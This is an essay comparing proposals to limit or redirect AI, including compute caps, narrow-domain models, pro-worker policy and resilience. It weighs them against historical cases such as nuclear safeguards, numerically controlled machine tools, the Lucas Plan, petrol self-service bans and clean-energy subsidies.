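Checking every workplace is expensive. Suppose a clinic saves $50,000 a year by letting AI do work that the law reserves for people, and inspectors catch 2 percent of such clinics each year. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 million to make breaking the law unprofitable. A single $10,000 fine, the Illinois maximum, would cost the clinic an average of $200 a year, unless the regulator treated every session as a separate offence. Aguirre's caps avoid this problem because there are few enough giant data centres to inspect them all.

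Limits on AI use are even harder to enforce when the work can be sent abroad as data. A firm that can't use AI for its accounts at home can send them to a contractor abroad who does, and receive the finished books the next morning. Limits are easiest to enforce when the work happens in a fixed place, someone there has a reason to complain, and a violator could lose a licence. Work on docks and in hospital wards meets these conditions, but bookkeeping and illustration mostly don't.

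Developers have no control over models that anyone can download. The European Commission notes that openly licensed models may be exempt from some of the Act's obligations. Aguirre would allow no such exemption from safety rules. But even his chip controls would cover only large operations, since the stricter checks start at clusters of roughly a thousand of the chips that were common when he wrote. A small company running a downloaded model on eight chips would escape them.

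### Relying on resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should mostly stop trying to restrict access to capable AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcing restrictions would require unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly intrusive surveillance. Restrictions would also leave society dependent on a few suppliers. If most products ran on the same model, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

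Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage when something goes wrong. For fraudulent email, this means better filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff who know what to look for. For biological weapons, it means much the same screening of orders that Drago and Laine want. They would place control at the lowest level possible, with the organisation or person using an AI system, because these users have context that the model lacks. They would also protect the free press and fair labour markets, because they think both help a society absorb shocks.

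They would object to much of what the restriction strategy relies on. They list removing dangerous abilities from a model among the measures that tend to weaken resilience, since defenders lose those abilities too. They also think labelling a whole domain high-risk may be a category error. Welfare administration, for example, includes both reading scanned forms and deciding who gets benefits, but only the decision about benefits can ruin somebody's life. Europe's exemption for narrow procedural tasks partly addresses this complaint.

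In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, joined by Rishi Bommasani, restated their position for a world of more capable AI. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and want resilience to "become central" among the defences. They criticise people who put their hopes in slowing AI down, though they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They also criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed and make technology fit around them, for example by banning AI legal advice. The Illinois law looks very similar to such a ban.

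Resilience measures have to keep pace with AI adoption, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. However, the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*.

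The approach suits misuse best and is much riskier as a defence against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand proof of reliability before they let AI make important decisions, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They accept that some of their policies, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if that view is wrong. This is a reason to pursue those policies last, which they partly concede by recommending caution. It does not count against filters, screening or better-protected power stations.

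Resilience and complementary use can also support each other. A regulator could require every hospital to treat patients safely for three days each year with its AI switched off. The hospital would have to keep enough doctors who can diagnose without it, and keep them in practice. An inspector could verify this by watching the drill, without having to classify any products. A power company or a tax office could face the same test. The test wouldn't preserve every job, since a hospital might need fewer doctors for an emergency than for a normal week. But it would preserve the ability to work without AI, which matters more for control than the number of people employed.

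### Which limits suit which proposal

Aguirre's proposed caps on AI computation are the easiest of these limits to enforce, because a few companies can measure how much is used. The caps are suited to delaying superhuman AI but would do almost nothing for wages. Their main risk is as much political as technical, since the United States and China would both have to give up systems that each fears the other will build.

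No law requires Suleyman's domain limits. The European Act regulates medical uses of AI but doesn't require the underlying model to know only medicine, so Microsoft can comply fully with a general-purpose model. Aguirre's liability exemption for narrow systems would fill the gap by rewarding companies that leave other abilities out of the model. The exemption would need an exception for dangerous specialities, and Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive.

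The pro-worker proposal is suited to purchasing, taxes and contracts, which can raise demand for workers without anyone having to define which machines compete with them. Outright bans on replacing people with AI make sense for the soldiers, police and judges who could block a coup. A state can list those jobs, knows who holds them and already controls who may do them. But the state is also the employer and would have the most to gain from breaking the ban.

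## Earlier attempts to steer technology toward chosen uses

People tried to separate the good uses of a technology from the bad ones long before AI, with widely varying success. Governments shared nuclear reactors while forbidding bombs, unions helped design machines for skilled operators, two American states kept drivers from pumping their own petrol, and taxpayers bought solar panels that were too expensive to sell without subsidies.

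In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can yet predict its effects on society. By the time the effects are plain, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. AI agents fit this "Collingridge dilemma" well. A ban on them in 2012 would have affected almost nobody, but the people who studied the question couldn't agree on what an agent would look like. Now everyone can see what agents do, and many companies have arranged their work around them. Collingridge advised spending less effort on prediction and favoring choices that people can later reverse.

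*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, tests the dilemma against later experience and finds it weaker than it sounds. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made carmakers clean up the exhaust, but the late rules still worked because regulators could measure the pollutants. Late regulation works only if the harm builds gradually and people can still undo it. Governments may have enough time to respond to job losses from AI, but they might not have enough to respond to a loss of control. The article also lists AI among "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many different activities, so rules written for everything under that name tend to restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

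### Peaceful reactors and the bomb

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful use. Under the Atoms for Peace programme that followed, the United States helped other countries obtain reactors and nuclear materials in return for promises not to make weapons with them. But reactor fuel produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs, even when the reactor is run for electricity or research.

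Canada agreed in 1955 to provide India with a research reactor, and the United States agreed to supply its heavy water. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana). But the agreement provided few ways to check that it did, and India insisted that peaceful purposes could include explosives. By 1968, Canada had found signs that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's account of declassified documents.

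In 1970 the United States told India that it would not regard any explosive made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor as peaceful, according to Schneider's diplomatic cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. India tested a device in 1974, using plutonium mostly from CIRUS, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Abraham and Ramana point out that such an explosion is technically no different from setting off a weapon. The restriction had depended on what India intended, and the difference between the AI assistant for disabled cleaners and Amazon's app for delivery drivers also depends on intention.

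Inspecting the material itself was a better safeguard, though an imperfect one. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material and pass it off as scrap or processing losses, according to the same cable. After the test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common rules for what they would sell and to whom.

The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has gone much better overall than the Indian case suggests. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them started one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver, so about two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it.

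The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian reactors in some ways helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave a country more technical ability to build weapons, but they also made a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging to the country. Much of this was deliberate, because governments had feared from the beginning that reactors would spread the bomb and adopted policies that helped prevent it.

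Aguirre's caps on computing power copy the most successful part of this system. They apply to physical chips, and a country that imports its chips would have a lot to lose by cheating. But inspectors can account for plutonium by weight, whereas a thief can copy an AI model endlessly and leave the original in place. Countries hope never to use nuclear weapons, so AI agents are harder to give up, because a company without them loses sales every day.

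### Machines that needed a skilled operator

Until the 1940s, a skilled machinist usually guided a metal-cutting machine by hand. Eglash's *Social Choice in Machine Design* compares two ways American engineers then developed to automate the work. In General Electric's record-playback system of 1946–47, a machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. In numerical control, which the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on from 1949 to 1959, programmers described the part mathematically and converted the description into cutting commands.

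Numerical control won, although the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. The military spent $62 million on development alone. The historian David Noble argued that technical merit did not decide the contest. According to his *Forces of Production*, the Air Force created the market for numerical control, and industry rejected promising alternatives partly because they left control of production with machinists. His earlier *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) presented the case as evidence against the idea, which Mechanize now defends for AI, that technology follows a path of its own.

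The Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble* describes the book's reception as sharply divided. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows both disputed its account of what automation did to workers. Kuttner, who ran a tool-making firm in Michigan, accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting. But he argued that these companies owned less than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines, and that in small workshops the machines gave machinists more skilled work. Fallows admired Noble's history of the machines but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of their skills.

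Record-playback also protected machinists less than it appears to. It needed a machinist to make the first part but not the next thousand, so it protected skilled work only where customers ordered a few parts at a time. A company that records its best technicians and trains an AI model on the recordings is doing much the same thing. Aircraft makers also had a technical reason to prefer numerical control, because a recording could not easily produce a shape that no machinist could cut by hand.

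*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* measures the effects of computerizing numerical control. Between 1970 and 2010, the industries most exposed to these machines raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Workers in the affected areas moved from metal to other manufacturing, and some went back to school. Union members' bargaining position shielded them from the job losses, since union and non-union factories could buy the same machines.

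Noble's evidence is strongest on how the Air Force steered the technology. The Air Force funded years of research on a rival to record-playback and bought the result before ordinary firms wanted it, without banning record-playback. A health service or school system that wanted AI tools for its staff could do the same, but it would have to keep paying while the tools performed poorly, as the Air Force did.

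### Two plans from the workforce

Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, had 18,000 workers in 17 factories and 13 unions, according to *The Lucas Aerospace Plan* (Rai, 2016). When the workers faced job cuts in the mid-1970s, their representatives formed a joint committee and asked what else the company could make with the same people and machines. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee (1976) proposed replacing some of the company's military work with products of social value, including medical equipment and heat pumps. According to *The Lucas Plan*, the workers also looked for ways to organise production that would leave the operator in charge of the machine.

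International Socialism, which warned readers against rushing to copy the plan, reported that a government minister had called it the most impressive work he had seen from trade unionists and that the *Financial Times* also admired it. But management refused to negotiate, according to openDemocracy's *When the workers nearly took control*, and some trade unions opposed the plan. In 1978 the company went ahead with 2,000 redundancies, according to the left-wing website communist.red's *The Lucas Plan at 40*.

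The Lucas workers had prototypes and knew the factories, but they had no say over investment, and the company never carried out their plan. Nobody knows whether the products would have sold, so the case is poor evidence about whether useful alternatives can compete. It is quite good evidence that a design needs the support of whoever pays for production. This matters for Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's proposal to give workers a voice in how companies adopt AI, because a voice was nearly all the Lucas workers had.

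Newspaper workers in Scandinavia began from a stronger position. Computers were about to replace manual typesetting and page layout, and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted tools that would preserve and improve its members' skilled work. Its UTOPIA project ran from 1981 to 1985 with public money from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, according to Bauhaus Dessau. Before the equipment was built, graphic workers and designers tried it out together, using cardboard mock-ups to lay out pages and slide shows to imitate a computer screen. The workers could then object to a design while it was still easy to change. This is a practical answer to Collingridge, because the workers learned about some of the effects early.

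The method was a lasting success. Lundin's *Designing Democracy* traces the Scandinavian school of system development, in which future users help design a system, back to UTOPIA. The typesetters' jobs were harder to preserve. In 1985, the year active work on the project ended, the program PageMaker brought page layout to ordinary desktop computers, and over the following years journalists and office workers took over much of the typesetters' work. Good tools for typesetters couldn't prevent this, because the competition came from people who no longer needed a typesetter.

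The project also had unusual partners, including a state-owned computer supplier and newspapers with ties to the labour movement. An American hospital that buys AI from a large technology company would have much less control over the design.

### Work that the law reserves for people

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. The ban began as a fight between businesses. According to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*, Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack with lower prices, and rivals tried to scare him off, even shooting at his station, before they proposed the law. Supporters argued that attendants prevented fires and that the ban protected jobs. Oregon followed with its own ban in 1951, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026).

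The safety argument for banning self-service petrol weakened as pumps improved. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) reports that 23 states had bans in 1968, but only New Jersey and Oregon still did by 1992, when close to 80 percent of petrol sold in the country was self-service. It also reports that the two remaining bans had slowed the spread of convenience stores at petrol stations. A rule that protects one job can therefore prevent others from being created, although shop assistants and pump attendants earn about the same.

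In 2018, Oregon began letting drivers in its less populated counties pump their own gas, which let economists measure the cost of the ban on self-service. Melo (2024), in *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, studied the change with daily prices from individual stations. Prices in the affected counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, which would save a household with three drivers about $90 a year, according to Reason's *Study*. Melo expects a larger drop in New Jersey and in Oregon's cities, where wages are higher, according to Cato Institute's *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices*.

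The number of jobs at stake is less certain. *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, 2012) calculated that Oregon would have 7,403 petrol station workers instead of 9,810 if it had as many per person as neighbouring Washington, which allowed self-service. That suggests the ban supported about 2,400 jobs, a quarter of the total, although the two states differ in other ways.

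If Oregonians buy 1.5 billion gallons a year, an extra 4.4 cents a gallon costs drivers $66 million, or roughly $27,000 for each of the 2,400 attendant jobs. That is about a low-paid worker's annual wage. Each driver paid so little that few had much reason to fight the law, and Oregon didn't fully repeal it until 2023.

American railway unions won similar protection. From the early twentieth century, "full crew" laws in several states set the minimum number of people on a train. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but many still carried a fireman. In 1963 a federal arbitration board ruled that railways could gradually eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. In 2024 the federal railway regulator required at least two people on most trains, although it had withdrawn an earlier proposal in 2019 because accident data did not support it.

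Such laws are easy to enforce, because anyone can see who is pumping the gas or count the people in a cab. They can keep people employed for decades at a modest cost, but they don't make those workers necessary. An attendant who threatened to strike would have little leverage, since drivers in other states manage alone and the legislature could end the job with one vote. So if the aim is to prevent gradual disempowerment, a law of this kind is not enough, because it protects workers' wages but not the influence that used to come with useful work.

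### Making clean energy pay

While American energy prices were stable, manufacturers used new ideas to make air conditioners cheaper to buy. After oil prices jumped, they made air conditioners that used less electricity. This is an example of directed technical change, in which prices and policies affect which technologies people invent as well as which they buy. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence that higher energy prices redirect innovation in this way.

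*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) turned the idea into a theory of how long a government has to intervene. In the paper's model, the economy makes everything from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power. Researchers choose which input to improve, and they build on the best technology so far. A larger market attracts them to the input that people already use more, while a higher price attracts them to the scarcer one.

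The balance depends on ε (epsilon), which measures how easily one input can take the other's place:

clean input used ÷ dirty input used = (price of dirty ÷ price of clean)<sup>ε</sup>

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily people switch between clean and dirty power when relative prices change. If the price of clean power halves relative to dirty power, the ratio of clean to dirty power use rises eightfold when ε is 3, but only 1.4-fold when ε is 0.5. When ε is high and the dirty technology starts ahead, nearly everyone uses it, so researchers improve it further and it gains more users. Clancy, in *When Technology Goes Bad*, calls this a "self-fulfilling doom loop". A government can reverse the loop by taxing dirty power and funding research on clean power until clean power is good enough to attract researchers without help.

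| How well clean power can replace dirty power | What prevents an environmental disaster |
|---|---|
| Very well (ε well above 1) | Taxes and research subsidies for a limited time |
| Fairly well (ε only a little above 1) | Permanent intervention |
| Poorly (ε below 1) | An end to long-run economic growth |

The best policy in the model combines a tax with a research subsidy, because a tax high enough to redirect research on its own would do unnecessary damage to the economy. Delay also lengthens the transition. Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean, and whichever one researchers work on improves by 3 percent a year. If all researchers switch to clean technology today, it catches up in about 23 years. If the government waits ten years while they improve dirty technology, catching up takes about 33 years from then.

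Solar power has broadly followed the optimistic case. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and other countries also subsidised it before it could compete. The growing market made solar power cheaper. According to Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, after ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, a module costs about 11 percent (0.8<sup>10</sup>) of its original price.

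But a cheap alternative doesn't remove the technology it was meant to replace. Wilson (2025) writes that renewable electricity is accelerating but fossil fuels still dominate the energy system. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes the hope that subsidizing clean technology would let governments avoid the political conflict of restricting dirty technology.

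### Why AI would be harder to redirect

The model seems at first to apply to the pro-worker proposal. Passengers don't care whether a mechanic with an excellent assistant or a machine alone repaired their plane, so the two are close substitutes. A temporary push could then be enough to make assistants the better investment.

Unlike solar research, which does nothing for coal, research on AI assistants often improves AI replacements too. If a government pays a company to make its general-purpose model better at diagnosing faults for mechanics, the company can use the improved model in the headset that lets airlines do without mechanics. The subsidy then improves both technologies and leaves the gap between them unchanged. To have the intended effect, it would have to fund things that help assistants more than replacements, such as research on when people should trust an AI's advice, or narrow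 tools that need an expert operator.

The worker's wage also limits how cheap the complementary option can become. A solar panel can keep getting cheaper until it undercuts coal, but an airline that gives its mechanics an assistant still has to pay the mechanics, even if the assistant is free. Once a replacement costs less than a mechanic's wage, the assistant can compete only if mechanics using it still do something the replacement can't. Keeping AI complementary to human work might therefore require permanent support, whereas solar power needed it only temporarily.

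Clancy also applies the model to the choice between AI that does what people want and AI with dangerous goals of its own. The policy would be to shrink the market for the dangerous kind and subsidise alignment research. The model fits this choice better, because customers who have reliable AI lose nothing by going without the unreliable kind. But the policy would also make AI safer to use in place of workers, so it wouldn't protect jobs.

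### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general version of this approach, called differential technological development, in *Superintelligence* (2014). It aims to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it, so that protection arrives before the danger. It doesn't require anyone to stop an invention forever. Sandberg gives the example of researchers trying to put quantum-resistant encryption in place before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption.

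Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues divide protective technologies into three types in *Differential technology development* (2022). Safety technologies change the risky technology, as an off switch does. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the risky technology, as DNA order screening does. Substitutes provide a similar benefit with less risk, as solar power does. AI that helps workers would be a substitute for AI that replaces them. The published version (2024) calls the approach *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

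Speeding up a technology takes much less cooperation than slowing it down. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to build a dangerous system. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. With 50 developers, it is 99.5 percent. The same arithmetic helps protective technologies, because one willing funder out of 50 may be enough. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, accordingly expect delay to be difficult unless a handful of coordinating actors lead the field.

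In Sandberg's survey of earlier bans, they tended to work when the technology needed large and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when one body made the decision. Human cloning has stayed rare mainly because hardly anyone wants it. American limits on exporting encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. A 2006 law against online gambling did better by stopping banks from processing the payments, which kept the American market from growing, although some people still gambled. None of the bans worked perfectly. Training the largest AI models does need visible equipment, but many people want the result, and a finished model is as portable as encryption code.

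Sandberg also doubts that limiting what AI may do is the best response to its dangers. Keeping industrial robots away from people works in a factory, but similar limits on AI would exclude many of its most valuable uses, including driverless cars and answering open-ended questions. Because AI is so desirable, Sandberg thinks making its motives safe is more plausible than confining it. However, imperfect alignment methods are a reason to want limits for longer. Sandberg warns that changing the order of inventions works less well with general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict. This problem also applies to encouraging AI that complements human work.

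### How the AI proposals compare with the earlier cases

Five recurring features of these cases help a restriction work: outsiders can detect violations, there are few producers to watch, a good substitute exists, complying requires little sacrifice, and the people whose support matters agree to it. The scores below are judgements, and the last three rows are about AI.

| Attempt | Visible line | Few producers | Good substitute | Small cost | Wide agreement | Result |
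|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Partly: material, not intention | Yes | Partly: reactors and allies' protection | For most states | Mostly | Ten countries got weapons, out of 31 that considered them |
| Record-playback | Yes | Yes | Partly: not for complex shapes | Unclear | No | Lost to numerical control |
| Lucas plan | Yes | Yes: one company | Never tested | Unclear | No | Rejected |
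| UTOPIA | No | No | For a few years | Partly | Among its partners | The method lasted, many of the jobs did not |
| Self-service petrol bans | Yes | No | Yes: an attendant | Yes | Only in some states | One state left |
| Railway crew laws | Yes | Yes | Yes: a larger crew | Disputed | No | Delayed job cuts |
| Clean energy | Yes | No | Yes, after long support | Not at first | Partly | Much cheaper, but fossil fuels still dominate |
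| Aguirre's limits on AGI | Partly: computation, not ability | Yes | Partly: AI tools | No | No | Not tried |
| Suleyman's domain limits | Partly | Yes, for the largest models | For some scientific problems | No | No | Microsoft also builds general models |
| Pro-worker policy | No | No | Partly, while people add something | Small in public services | Partly | Mostly not tried |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one strength can make up for several weaknesses. The petrol bans had to cover thousands of stations, but violations were obvious and compliance was cheap. Clean energy was expensive and contested, but it advanced because the substitute kept improving. The Lucas plan had a clear line and a single producer, but neither helped once that producer refused.

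Aguirre's limits most resemble nuclear safeguards, but they lack the agreement that made those safeguards work. Most countries accepted the rules on nuclear weapons because they were safer if their neighbours had no bomb either. Governments might come to see superhuman AI the same way if they believed they could not control their own systems, since a country gains nothing from being first to build a system it cannot control. A government that expects to keep control has an incentive to race, so agreement depends as much on evidence about alignment as on diplomacy.

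Under Suleyman's limits, buyers would have to give up a more useful product, except for tasks that suit a system like AlphaFold. In the earlier cases, people rarely settled for less useful products for long without a law or a subsidy.

Compliance with a pro-worker policy is hardest to see when the policy applies to every product in the economy, but a government can choose a rule that is easier to check. For example, if a school authority commits to keeping its teachers, an inspector can count them as easily as petrol attendants, but can't tell from the count whether the pupils still need them.
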